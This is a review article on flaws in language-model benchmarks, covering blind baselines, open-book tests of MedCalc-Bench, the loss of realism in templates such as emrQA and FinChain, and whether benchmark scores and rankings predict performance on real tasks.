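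**The debiased version.** To reduce the guessing, Brown and colleagues wrote filters for each type of question and removed 2,768 questions, or 54 percent.

| Trained LLaVA-Video-7B | With video | Without video | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |

Removing the same share of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. But debiasing increased the difference by more than four points for only two of seven models, the two with the highest blind scores on the original set. Training still raised LLaVA-Video-7B's blind score on the debiased set from 20.3 to 32.0, so some patterns remain. Removing questions can also create new patterns, and the researchers did not repeat their diagnosis on the smaller set.

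The filters also changed the mix of questions. They removed 85.7 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2.3 percent of the easy ones. They also removed objects whose sizes are close to the average for their type, which leaves a larger share of unusual objects than real rooms contain. Rewriting questions or adding more varied examples may therefore be better than deleting half the test. Brown and colleagues offer the debiased set as a separate test, not as a replacement for the original.

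The diagnosis also depends on the method. Of the 200 questions that the language model ranked highest for removal, only 68 were among the simpler program's top 1,000. And a low score after training doesn't prove that a benchmark has no shortcuts, because a stronger model might find some.

A shortcut is not always a fault, since a person who estimates the length of a dishwasher also relies on knowing how large dishwashers usually are. Whether that knowledge counts as part of the skill depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure, so Brown and colleagues leave that decision to the benchmark's makers.

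### Weather questions without weather data

On ZephyrusBench, GPT-5 mini scored 17 percent in the blind baseline and 61.2 percent as an agent with data and tools. It scored 58.5 percent when it had to write one complete program instead of inspecting intermediate results and revising its approach.

This is good evidence that most correct answers on ZephyrusBench depend on the data and tools. Varambally and colleagues interpret the 17 percent as a measure of the model's prior knowledge of weather, but some of it must come from lucky guesses. The figure also doesn't show how well a model could do after learning the answer patterns. To find out, the makers could train a text model on some of the questions and test it on others, keeping all questions about the same place and dates in the same set.

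The 44-point improvement comes from both the weather data and the ability to run code, because the model in the blind test had neither. A third condition, with a code interpreter but no data, would separate their effects.

In ZephyrusBench, an agent can also get a question wrong without making a mistake. To answer questions about future weather, it can run a forecasting model called Stormer, and if the forecast is wrong, the answer will be wrong too. Varambally and colleagues also ran a test in which the agents received the weather that actually followed instead of a forecast. This separates errors in the agent's analysis from errors in the forecast.

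### Failing for lack of a formula

MedCalc-Bench requires a model to remember the rule for each calculation, but Krohn-Grimberghe observed that doctors normally enter the patient's values into a calculator rather than memorise long scoring systems such as APACHE-II. In an "open-book" experiment, the prompt therefore included the calculator's formula or scoring table, along with the expected inputs and units.

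| Prompt | GLM-4.6V, 1,100 questions | GLM-4.7, 275 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.9% | 36.0% |
| With the calculator's rules | 81.5% | 85.5% |
| With the rules and a step-by-step procedure | 82.0% | 84.0% |

Supplying the rules raised GLM-4.6V's score by almost 30 points without any training. Adding instructions on how to choose the right hospital visit and extract the values made little further difference.

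Krohn-Grimberghe then gave the 198 questions that GLM-4.6V still failed under the third prompt to a stronger model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, which could also search the web and use tools. It solved 140 of them. Adding these to GLM-4.6V's 902 correct answers gives 1,042 out of 1,100, or 94.7 percent. The estimate rises to 97.4 percent if 10 ambiguous cases and another 19 failures that may be due to faulty references or grading are also counted as correct.

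From these results, the paper attributes about 30 points of the benchmark's difficulty to remembering formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic, and 3 to 5 to finding the right values. It concludes that MedCalc-Bench mostly tests recall and arithmetic, not clinical reasoning.

The conclusion about recall is largely convincing, because the improvement is far too large to be due to chance and appears in both models. But the exact size of the improvement is uncertain, because both models had access to Python, although nobody told them to use it, and they ran in different software. GLM-4.6V's original score was well above 34.8 percent, the best result for direct prompting on a public leaderboard for the same release. Krohn-Grimberghe suspects that the model sometimes used Python without being asked. If so, 51.9 percent is not a score for unaided calculation. The model may also have used Python more often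 once it had the formula, since a formula is easy to turn into code. Part of the improvement would then come from better arithmetic.

The open-book prompt added the rules but also changed the instructions. The original prompt asked the model to think step by step and give an answer, while the new one asked it to list every value with its unit and point out anything missing, which may have improved extraction. The rules also showed which version of a formula the benchmark uses, so a model that had remembered another valid version would improve too, even though it had not forgotten anything.

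The estimated ceiling is less certain because GPT-5.2-Thinking attempted only the 198 questions the first model failed, and the calculation assumes it would have solved the other 902. Testing a second model only on the first one's failures can raise the total but never lower it. If GPT-5.2-Thinking had failed about 27 of the other questions (3 percent), the lower estimate would drop from 94.7 to 92.3 percent.

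The estimate of 5 to 13 points for arithmetic is the least certain. It comes from comparing the open-book scores with those of a stronger model that had web access and tools, and that model is probably also better at reading notes. In one arithmetic error, GLM-4.7 calculated 0.9938⁵³ as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. This error of about 0.7 percent would not break the benchmark's 5 percent rule unless other errors added to it.

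The test may be useful even if it mostly measures recall. Many people ask a chatbot a medical question without pasting in the formula, so the answer depends on the model's recall. Background knowledge also helps a model detect when a formula doesn't apply. In the sodium question that Ye and colleagues found, a model with knowledge of why doctors make the correction could identify it as meaningless for that patient. It is fair to test this knowledge, but a benchmark's makers should call the result something like "medical calculation from memory". A hospital that plans to connect a model to a calculator needs the open-book score instead.

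### Checks for benchmark makers

**Blind baselines.** Any benchmark with images, data or documents should also report the score that the strongest available model gets without them, and ideally the score of a model trained on the other questions. This training takes little compute. For VSI-Bench, the whole procedure took Brown and colleagues about 36 minutes on one high-end chip. For formula-based templates, the makers can run a similar test by hiding one or more slot values and checking how often a model still gets the answer right. Hiding the two balances in the tax template would expose the trick of subtracting 4,500.

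The makers should also state how they count refusals, since a model may decline to describe a picture it can't see. *SAW-Bench* (2026), a visual test of awareness of one's surroundings, uses a text-only model to measure what language patterns alone contribute. Its instructions for extracting answers call for a random letter when a response matches none of the options, so a refusal can still earn credit. On CV-Bench, a similar choice changed the measured gain from training, which was 13.1 points when unreadable answers received a random option and about 18.4 when they counted as wrong.

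**Open-book and tool-enabled conditions.** Researchers can find out what makes a question hard by testing the same model with and without the formula, and with and without a calculator, while keeping the rest of the prompt the same. They need all four combinations because the effect of each aid depends on whether the model also has the other. Suppose a model extracts the right values 85 percent of the time, remembers the formula 65 percent of the time and calculates correctly 90 percent of the time, and that success at each step is independent of the others.

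| | No calculator | Calculator |
|---|---|---|
| No formula | 49.7% | 55.3% |
| Formula supplied | 76.5% | 85.0% |

The calculator adds 5.6 points without the formula and 8.5 with it, because accurate arithmetic doesn't help when the formula is wrong. The claim "arithmetic accounts for 8 points" is therefore incomplete without specifying whether the formula was supplied. A fifth test that also supplied the patient's values would show whether extracting those values explains the remaining 15 points.

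**Separate scores for extraction, method and arithmetic.** Krohn-Grimberghe recommends scoring the extracted values and the final answer separately. In one of the paper's examples, a patient's note contains a creatinine of 1.0 from a clinic visit and 2.0 from an emergency admission six days later. The benchmark expects the second value, which gives a kidney function of 30.28 millilitres per minute. GLM-4.7 used the right formula with the first value, which gives 60.57, twice the expected answer.

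A program can detect such cases by running the benchmark's code on the values the model extracted. If the result matches the model's answer but not the reference answer, the model made its mistake in extraction. If the values are correct but the answer is wrong, a program can evaluate the formula the model wrote to check whether the method or the arithmetic is wrong.

| Question | Values | Method | Arithmetic |
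|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney function: 60.57 instead of 30.28 | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Liver score: 19 from an older formula instead of 21 | Right | Differs from reference | Right |
| LDL cholesterol: 142 instead of 128 | Right | Right | Wrong |

A final-answer grader would just mark all three wrong. It can also mark an answer correct when the steps behind it contain mistakes. Krohn-Grimberghe's table of published results includes a 2025 study, *From Scores to Steps*, in which GPT-4o's score on a cleaned version of MedCalc-Bench fell from 62.7 to 43.6 percent under step-by-step evaluation.

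Separate scores require the model to write its values and formula in a form a program can read, so the test also measures formatting. Bean and colleagues recommend measuring that skill on its own and letting models try again after a formatting error. Otherwise, a model that reads the note correctly but misplaces a bracket would appear to have failed at extraction.

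## What is lost when real work becomes a template

A model may solve every instance of a template by the intended method and still be unprepared for the work that the template came from. People often blame a lack of "realism", but a question can be realistic in some ways and not in others. It helps to separate five properties:

1. The mix of tasks, meaning which ones practitioners do and how often.
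2. The wording, which in real requests is often short, vague or full of jargon.
3. The information supplied. A real request may leave out figures that the worker needs and include others that don't matter.
4. The number of defensible answers, which may be one, several or none.
5. The framing, meaning whether the worker has to decide what to calculate or somebody has already done so.

*Towards Ecologically Valid Research on Language User Interfaces* (2020) lists five common departures from realistic research, including synthetic language, artificial tasks and not working with prospective users. One of its examples of synthetic language is CLEVR, a benchmark about pictures of cubes and spheres.

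### One request, step by step

The owner of a small company might ask an accountant, "We made a good profit, so where has the cash gone? Is it tax?" Whoever turns this message into FinChain's tax template has to make several decisions, and each one leaves less work for the solver.

| Step | Result | What the solver no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a part that code can calculate | "How much cash did it pay in taxes?" | Consider other uses of cash, such as stock or loan repayments |
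| Look up the figures | Expense 30,000, taxes payable 6,000 and 9,000 | Find them in the accounts among similar entries |
| Settle doubtful points | None of the expense is deferred | Check whether that is true |
| Write out the question | One full sentence per fact | Interpret a vague message |
| Turn the figures into slots | Any expense from 25,000 to 50,000 | Notice a figure that looks odd for this company |

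The third step can change the answer. A company's tax expense may include deferred tax, which it will owe only in later years and which doesn't count as taxes payable. If 2,000 of the 30,000 is deferred, the company paid 30,000 − 2,000 − 3,000 = 25,000. The template's answer is 27,000, so 25,000 would be marked wrong even with FinChain's 5 percent tolerance. The template is correct only if there is no deferred tax, and this assumption is unstated.

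The accounting rule and two subtractions remain after all five steps, and they are worth testing. The first step removes the owner's actual question, since 27,000 doesn't explain where the cash went. The template also doesn't show how often owners ask such questions. Xie and colleagues drew ten instances from each of their 290 templates, so this template has the same weight as every other.

### emrQA

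The best-documented case is emrQA, the 2018 benchmark of questions about patients' records. Pampari and colleagues collected 976 questions by polling physicians at the US Veterans Administration, and another 5,696 from medical experts who had written them about 71 patient records. Software replaced the names of drugs, diseases and tests with blanks, and experts corrected the results. The team deliberately left the physicians' abbreviations, such as "pt" for "patient", and their mistakes in the templates.

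The templates lost much of their realism when the team filled them. The answers came from notes in which experts had already marked drugs, doses and diseases for other research projects, so a question could have an answer only if someone had marked the relevant information. Nobody had marked how much patients smoke, for example. Only 53 percent of the question types had answers. The existing annotations also determined the mix of tasks. One collection, annotated for medications, supplied 56 percent of the question-and-answer pairs, although the physicians' templates were most often about test results.

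*Clinical Reading Comprehension* (Yue, Jimenez Gutierrez and Sun, 2020) examined the two largest parts of emrQA, one about medications and the other about relations between medical problems, tests and treatments.

| | Medication | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 222,957 | 904,592 |
| Templates | 80 | 139 |
| Experts' rating of the answers, from 1 to 5 | 3.92 | 4.75 |
| Answers identical to the experts' own | 26% | 92% |
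| Answers containing the question's key phrase | 96% | 100% |
| Share of training questions that gave about the same accuracy as all of them | 20% | 5% |

The ratings and the two rows below them come from only 50 question-and-answer pairs in each part, but the 26 percent is too low to be due to chance. It is low because emrQA's answers are whole lines of a note, and many notes in the medication part break sentences across lines. In one case, the answer should have been "Clindamycin was changed to Flagyl", but the reference answer lacked everything before "Flagyl" and included an unrelated remark that the patient had no fever.

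The key phrases made the questions easy. A model can find out whether a patient has ever taken Flagyl by searching the note for that word, but a doctor might ask about metronidazole, the drug's generic name, and the search would fail. Yue and colleagues also looked at 100 questions that a strong reading model of the time got wrong. Only 2 percent of these errors might have come from missing medical knowledge. About 90 percent came from the dataset itself, mostly because the model found the key information but its answer began or ended at a different word from the reference answer.

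Medical experts then wrote 50 new questions about notes from another source, an intensive-care database. Yue and colleagues used these questions to test two models trained on emrQA's relation questions. The scores below measure how much an answer's words overlap with those of the reference answer.

| Test questions | Number | DocReader | ClinicalBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| emrQA's own test set | – | 94.9 | 93.1 |
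| emrQA's templates, new notes | 12 | 71.6 | 73.1 |
| emrQA's questions, reworded | 21 | 57.3 | 62.0 |
| Entirely new questions | 17 | 35.4 | 48.8 |

These figures are rough because each group has only 12 to 21 questions. But both models lost about 20 points even with the templates unchanged, so much of the drop came from unfamiliar notes and medical terms rather than the form of the questions. Both were small models trained on emrQA, so the size of their drop is not a good guide to how current models would do. The incomplete answers and repeated key phrases, however, are faults of the dataset and would distort a current model's score too.

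Bardhan, Roberts and Wang (2023) reviewed 47 papers in *Question Answering for Electronic Health Records*. They call emrQA's questions highly repetitive and not very realistic, but they also report evidence in favor of its templates. People had written 312 questions about 36 hospital discharge summaries, and in a random sample of 100 of those questions, 54 percent matched emrQA's templates. Unless the writers were imitating emrQA, its templates covered about half of what people ask about such a document. That suggests the choice of questions was a smaller problem than how the team filled in the templates and answered the questions.

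### How generated questions differ from real ones

More recent studies have compared generated questions with human-written ones. None tested templated domain benchmarks such as FinChain or EHRSQL, so their findings only partly apply to templates.

In *MONACO*, Wolfson, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) measured how natural the questions in nine benchmarks seem to readers. One benchmark was their own set of 1,315 general-knowledge questions, which they built by asking crowd workers to imagine what, say, a history professor or an amateur chef would want to know. Eighteen graduate students judged 900 questions, 100 from each benchmark. For each question, they chose the most likely writer (an expert, an ordinary user or a rule-based script) and rated how likely it was that the person asking already knew the answer.

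Four of the benchmarks contained partly machine-generated questions, a category that includes more than templates. The students were more likely to attribute these questions to a script and to think that the writer already knew the answer. "Who is the sibling of the producer of Embedded in Baghdad?" sounds like a quiz question, because nobody who needed that fact would ask for it this way. The students attributed 20 percent of Wolfson and colleagues' own questions to a script, compared with 7 percent for Natural Questions, a collection of search queries. Each student judged 50 questions, an average of one judgement per question, so the comparison is meaningful for whole benchmarks but not for single questions.

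This method can reveal stilted wording in a template, but not whether anyone needs the answer. The tax question reads naturally enough to pass, even though answering it would not help the owner.

In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo write new versions of two reading tests without using templates. DROP tests reasoning about quantities, and CondaQA tests negation. Language-processing researchers who compared the versions judged 81 percent of the generated DROP questions valid, and 78 percent of the original ones. Yet the generated questions were easier. All five models tested scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated DROP questions than on the originals. On CondaQA, the differences ranged from 0.4 to 14 points.

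The DROP comparison is not quite fair. The people who wrote the original questions had to find ones that an older model couldn't answer, and GPT-4 Turbo didn't have to. Gill and colleagues also removed unclear generated questions by keeping only those on which at least two of three people gave the same answer. The smaller CondaQA differences are probably a better guide to what is lost when a language model writes the questions.

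This finding matters for templates that a language model drafted, as in FinChain. Experts review such drafts for errors, but an error-free question can still be easier than anything a practitioner would ask, and their review won't catch that.

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, also studied questions that a language model had written freely, and had real requests to compare them with. They were building a chatbot for a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated the questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and the real requests came from 89 students, who reported what they had recently needed to know.

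| | Generated | Students' |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| About class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| About internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Answered by the three most-needed pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| No single page with the answer | 0% | 49% |

The share for the three most-needed pages leaves out student questions that no single page answers. They needed personal details or live information, or were too vague to match to a page. Students also worded their questions differently from the generated ones. They wrote things like "Timetable?", while a generated question might ask which administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester.

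Generating more questions would not have closed the gap. A random sample of 165 generated questions covered 93 percent of the topics in the full set, in nearly the same proportions. The extra questions covered more documents but were no closer to what students ask about. Kucia and Gawlik warn that people may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot. They also note that they used the question generator only with its default settings.

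The finding about uneven demand applies most directly to templates, because equal numbers of instances per template can't reflect it. The finding about missing information also applies, because a formula-based template normally supplies every number the solver needs.

The difference in length is less certain to hold for other datasets. In Bardhan and colleagues' review, questions that medical experts noted down while reading discharge summaries averaged 4.4 words, about half the length of emrQA's. But the questions physicians wrote about radiology reports for another dataset, RadQA, averaged 8.6 words, the same as emrQA's. How researchers collect questions seems to affect their length as much as whether they use templates.

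### The case for leaving things out

Xie and colleagues left document reading out of FinChain to isolate financial reasoning from the difficulty of extracting figures from documents. They describe it as a controlled test that complements benchmarks based on real documents. They acknowledge that its questions may lack the variety and context of real financial texts, and that it doesn't cover qualitative judgements such as assessing risk.

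This is a good argument, because a realistic test often can't show why a model failed. If a model with the company's full accounts tells the owner that the company paid 30,000 in tax, it might have overlooked the balance sheet, not known the rule, or misunderstood the message. If it gives the same answer to the template, where all the figures are in the question, overlooking the balance sheet can't be the reason. Krohn-Grimberghe's open-book experiment on MedCalc-Bench had a similar advantage, because the prompt changed while the patient notes stayed the same.

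Realistic questions also allow shortcuts. Because the Warsaw students often needed the same few pages, a program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would include the right one 54.5 percent of the time. The three search systems that Kucia and Gawlik tested found the right page 52.7 to 54.5 percent of the time. On the generated questions, the fixed list would succeed only 23.3 percent of the time, while the search systems succeeded 82 to 90 percent of the time. The generated questions therefore gave much better evidence that the systems could search at all.

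But this argument holds only if reasoning begins after somebody has selected the figures. In the owner's case, an accountant would think of deferred tax while reading the accounts, and knowing to look for it is a financial skill. A model could get every FinChain question right without having to check for a missing item.

Benchmark makers could keep the advantages of control by restoring the lost properties one at a time. They could test a model on the tax template, then on the same question with the figures inside a full set of accounts, and then with the owner's message in place of the question. If its accuracy fell from 95 to 90 to 60 percent, the main difficulty would be interpreting the request, which testing only the last version would not reveal.

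### Putting realism back

Asking practitioners what they do is the most direct way to improve the choice of tasks. The hospital poll behind EHRSQL found needs that earlier benchmarks had missed. Staff often used expressions like "today" or "last month", so Lee and colleagues built a system of time slots. Their questions also draw on 13.5 database tables on average, compared with five for MIMICSQL, an earlier benchmark with rule-generated questions. The templates don't show how often people asked each question. Keeping those counts would take almost no effort, and a benchmark could then report a score weighted by demand beside the plain average. Where no poll exists, a small sample is still useful. Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 real queries before putting a system into use and comparing them with the generated ones.

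Unanswerable questions make the supplied information more realistic, but few benchmarks have them. Bardhan and colleagues compared 14 datasets on clinical notes, and only four include such questions. In RadQA, 29 percent of the physicians' questions have no answer in the report. EHRSQL also includes unanswerable questions, and the organisers of a 2024 competition based on it added more. *Overview of the EHRSQL 2024 Shared Task on Reliable Text-to-SQL Modeling* (2024) sets the broader goal that a model should also decline questions it would probably get wrong.

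Asking for missing information can also be a sensible response, as declining to answer is. An accountant who lacks the deferred tax figure would ask for it, and a student who writes "Timetable?" needs a chatbot that asks which course. A benchmark with one question and one reply can't give credit for a good follow-up question unless its makers also write the next turn.

Paraphrasing changes only the wording of a question. Bardhan and colleagues count an average of one paraphrase per question type in MIMICSQL, seven in emrQA and 21 in EHRSQL. Rewording lowered the scores of models in 2020, but it made no significant difference to current models on EngTrace. Paraphrases also can't imitate the students' queries, because real queries often leave out part of the meaning that a paraphrase has to keep.

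Templates taken from working documents, like the ZephyrusBench tasks based on weather agency reports, cover things that professionals write about. But a report contains the forecasters' conclusions, not the questions they considered on the way. Selecting only claims that measurements can confirm also removes most of the judgement. DiSCQ, another dataset in the review by Bardhan and colleagues, kept more of the process. Medical experts wrote down questions as they read discharge summaries and marked the passage that prompted each one. This produced 2,029 questions, far fewer than emrQA's million, and no program can compute their answers.

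Real data contains missing values, odd abbreviations and conflicting entries that a random number generator would not produce, but it doesn't make the questions realistic. emrQA used real patient notes, yet a model could answer most of its questions by matching words. The two models also did worse on unfamiliar notes, which suggests that data from one place may not represent another.

Framing, or deciding what to compute, is the hardest property to restore, because the code that produces the correct answer can run only after someone has made that decision. A benchmark could give a model the owner's message and the full accounts and ask where the cash went. A good reply might mention tax, unsold stock and a loan repayment, in an order that depends on the company, so a person or another model would have to grade it against a rubric.

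## Whether scores predict performance on practitioners' tasks

Transfer is the degree to which benchmark scores or rankings predict results on practitioners' own tasks. For example, a model's FinChain score might be a fair guide to how well it answers a company owner who asks where the cash went, even though that question differs from FinChain's tax question. Nobody can determine transfer just by reading the benchmark's questions, because a test may leave out most of what makes the work hard and still rank models correctly.

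### Level, ranking and gain

People use benchmark scores to predict how well models will perform at work, how they will rank, and how much an improvement will help. Suppose four models answer a set of finance templates and then reply to 100 messages from company owners, and accountants count the replies they would send without changes.

| Model | Templates solved | Replies fit to send |
|---|---|---|
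| A | 95% | 60% |
| B | 88% | 45% |
| C | 80% | 40% |
| D | 70% | 15% |

The models rank in the same order on the benchmark and at work, so a firm that chose the highest scorer would get the best of them for its work. But the scores overstate how well the models perform at work. A firm that expected 95 usable replies from model A would get 60. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct this, since the shortfall ranges from 35 to 55 points. The size of a gain on the benchmark also doesn't reliably predict the size of the gain at work. Moving from D to C adds 10 points on the templates and 25 at work, while moving from C to B adds 8 points on the templates and 5 at work.

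A firm that wants to send a model's replies unchecked needs to know how well the model will perform on its tasks. If the firm is only choosing a supplier, it just needs to know how the models rank on those tasks. A developer deciding whether an expensive change is worthwhile needs to know how much the change will improve performance.

Models can also perform better in practice than their benchmark scores indicate. Giving one model the rules raised its MedCalc-Bench score by almost 30 points, and a hospital that connects a model to a calculator should expect performance closer to the higher score.

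Researchers often use Kendall's τ to measure how well two rankings agree. It is the share of pairs of models that both tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Four models form six pairs. In the example, all six agree, so τ is 1. If B and C swapped places in the ranking on work tasks, five pairs would agree and one would not, so τ would be 5/6 − 1/6 = 0.67. Unrelated rankings average about 0, and a complete reversal gives −1.

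### Easy and hard tasks in ZephyrusBench

Some evidence comes from comparing easy and hard tasks within one templated benchmark, ZephyrusBench. The easy tasks are mostly lookups, such as finding the highest temperature in a region. The hard ones include detecting extreme weather and writing forecast discussions, which are much closer to a forecaster's job. Varambally and colleagues built agents from five language models and found that the agents did much worse on the hard tasks than on the easy ones.

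| Difficulty | Correct answers, from weakest to strongest agent |
|---|---|
| Easy | 76.2–90.9% |
| Medium | 49.3–63.5% |
| Hard | 14.2–37.7% |

The best agent averaged 0.27 out of 1 on written reports. It scored 0.43 on discussions of the weather in the continental United States, but every model failed completely at three-month global climate forecasts.

A report score of 0.27 is hard to interpret. It combines precision, the share of the agent's checkable claims that the official report supports, with recall, the share of the official report's points that the agent covers:

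score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent with a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.16 gets an F1 score of 0.27, and so does an agent with 0.27 on both. The first agent's report is short and mostly accurate, while the official report contradicts most of what the second agent wrote. It would also help to know how a second forecaster would score on the same weather, since two experts may mention different points.

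The drop from about 80 percent on lookups to about 25 percent on hard tasks reflects harder work, stricter or noisier grading, and the limits of weather prediction, so it doesn't by itself show that success on lookups fails to carry over to real forecasting. A program marks a temperature correct if it is close enough to the true value, while a language model grades a report by comparing its claims with a text that someone else wrote. Hard tasks can also depend on a weather forecast that turns out wrong.

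Researchers could test whether poor analysis explains an agent's low report score by turning the points of an official report into individual questions with computed answers. If the agent answered most of them correctly and still got 0.27 for its own report, its analysis would be sound, and the low score would come from its choice of what to mention or from the grading. The test would still use published reports as its standard, and these are only part of forecasters' daily work.

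ZephyrusBench also shows that an overall score can hide an improvement in written reports. Letting an agent work step by step, instead of writing one complete program, added only 0.8 to 2.7 points to the overall score with OpenAI's models and lowered it with Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-30B. But it clearly improved the reports, because the single-program agents only printed their program's output. A team that needs written reports might reject the better design if it looked only at the overall score.

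### Generated questions and real ones

Two studies make a more direct comparison by testing the same search systems on both generated and real questions. Language models wrote the generated questions from documents, without templates, so the results apply to templated benchmarks only by analogy.

van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, tested systems that search a document collection and pass the best passages to a language model, which writes the answer. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. They used two public question sets and two sets of real queries from users of in-house assistants at the software company Pega. GPT-4o wrote 100 further questions, with reference answers, for each of the four document collections.

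In their first experiment, the researchers changed only the search settings and kept the language model the same. One system gave the model a single passage, another gave it five, and two gave it up to ten. These four systems ranked mostly the same on the generated questions as on the human ones. The average τ was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences an answer shares with the reference, and 0.67 with two other similarity measures. However, the systems consistently scored lower on the human questions.

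In the second experiment, the search settings stayed the same and five different language models wrote the answers. This time the rankings often disagreed, and some values of τ were negative. van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of question involve different tasks and that the generated questions favour certain writing styles. Style may well have mattered, since GPT-4o wrote the answer key and was also one of the five models tested. But style can't explain all the disagreement, because the rankings also disagreed on measures that don't use a reference answer.

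These results come from four or five systems at a time, too few for the researchers to test statistical significance. Agreement was also relatively easy to achieve in the first experiment, because passing on more passages generally helped on both kinds of question. Most people use benchmarks to choose between models, which is harder because each model has its own strengths. Templated benchmarks with numerical answers should at least be less affected by style, because an answer of 27,000 dollars is the same however it is worded.

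In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured a gain while studying the search system of the Danish National Encyclopedia. The encyclopedia has about 240,000 articles, and the system declines to answer when it finds no sources. The cheaper of two search methods, hybrid search, combines keyword matching with a comparison of meanings. The more expensive one, HyDE, has a language model write an imaginary answer and then looks for articles that resemble it.

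To make the study's artificial queries, GPT-5.2 wrote requests based on the encyclopedia's articles, and GPT-3.5 Turbo shortened them to keyword phrases. The real queries came from the site's search logs. There were 1,000 queries of each kind. On the generated keyword queries, HyDE's success rate in finding sources was 32.9 percentage points higher than hybrid search's. On the real queries, HyDE found sources for 86.4 percent and hybrid search for 72.2 percent, a difference of 14.2 points.

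HyDE beat hybrid search on both the generated and the real queries, but its lead was more than twice as large on the generated ones. HyDE found sources for 93 to 95 percent of generated queries, a higher share than for real ones. Subtracting its lead puts hybrid search at 60 to 62 percent, a lower share than for real ones. Hussain and Nielbo explain that real users tend to type a bare topic, such as "human anatomy", that matches the title or text of an article. The generated phrases had a richer vocabulary and overlapped less with the articles' wording.

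The size of the gain matters because HyDE is slow. A query took 96 seconds from start to finish with HyDE and 37 with hybrid search, so using HyDE for 100 queries adds 5,900 seconds. That is about three extra minutes per success if HyDE succeeds on 33 queries that would otherwise fail, and about seven if it succeeds on 14. On real traffic, Hussain and Nielbo did better by running the faster searches first and calling the language model only when these found nothing. This cut the average delay by 31.8 percent compared with always using HyDE and slightly improved the answers, as rated by another language model.

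They also say the generated queries imply that language-model help is needed in over 90 percent of cases, compared with 27.8 percent for real queries. These figures don't seem to follow the same rule. The 27.8 percent are the real queries for which hybrid search found nothing, and by that rule only about 38 to 40 percent of the generated keyword queries would need help. The change from 32.9 to 14.2 points is the sounder comparison.

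Generated questions can understate a gain as well as exaggerate it. van Elburg and colleagues also measured how relevant the retrieved passages were. The system that passed on a single passage did clearly worse than the others on most of the human question sets but about as well on the generated questions, which therefore missed most of the benefit of retrieving more passages. Since the error can go in either direction depending on the study, no standard correction can fix it.

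### What makes rankings agree

Comparing only a handful of systems makes it hard to find out when rankings carry over. *Gold vs. Translation* (Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) used 29 models to examine whether translated tests can stand in for tests written in the local language. It compared the models' results on existing machine translations of MMLU's exam questions with their results on Estonian, Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Lithuanian tests, in seven pairings.

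Agreement depended on the content. For exams on widely taught subjects, τ reached 0.89, so the two tests ranked about 94 percent of model pairs in the same order. For questions about Swedish people and events, τ was 0.51, or about 75 percent of pairs. That test was also the only one with open-ended answers, so the difference in format may explain some of the disagreement.

But high agreement may simply reflect the models' sizes, which ranged from fewer than 1.7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Thellmann and colleagues therefore predicted each local score from a model's size and its general command of the language, then added the translated score and checked how much the prediction improved.

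For Skolprov, a set of Swedish university entrance and professional licensing exams, translated MMLU scores explained a further 12.8 percent of the variation between models (95 percent interval 3.8 to 25.3), beyond what the models' size and command of Swedish explained. For the questions about Sweden, the scores added nothing significant, so they would have been little help to a company that wanted to know which model knows most about Sweden.

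Work tasks differ from exams, but the same reasoning suggests that a templated benchmark should best predict performance on tasks that share its content. FinChain scores should predict how well models calculate interest and tax in an office more accurately than how well they interpret an owner's message, because the templates share content with those calculations. Researchers can test this prediction using the same control for general strength.

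### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research group that follows AI progress, has compared models' benchmark results with their performance on real tasks from its own office. Its capabilities index combines scores from many benchmarks into one number per model. In an October 2026 test, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model received roughly the information a new employee would get, along with a workspace and a Google account, and had one attempt without human help.

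*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models each met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published a month later, gives results for six newer models. None of them met the employee standard, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the index.

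In October, GPT-6 Astra had 169 on the index and Claude Fable 5.1 had 166, but they tied on Epoch's tasks. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 but still fell short of the standard. Its work may still have been better than its predecessor's, because a pass mark doesn't measure progress below it. The two rounds may also not be fully comparable, because Epoch changes its set of tasks. Hong and colleagues had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try.

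With only 11 tasks, the tie in October could hide a real difference, and a large gap could be partly luck. If one model averages 17 points more than another on these tasks, and the difference varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95 percent interval for the average difference runs from about 4 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 30 points, it runs from −3 to 37, which includes zero. Even a clear gap between two models with equal index scores would show only that such gaps can occur, not how often.

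Epoch's figures also don't measure the share of its work that models can complete. Hong and colleagues would have rejected or sent back every result from a model that met 65 percent of the requirements. If a task has ten requirements and a model meets each with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others, it meets all ten only 35 percent of the time. The average excludes the chart task, which the models can do, so it is lower than it would otherwise be and describes only the tasks that remain difficult.

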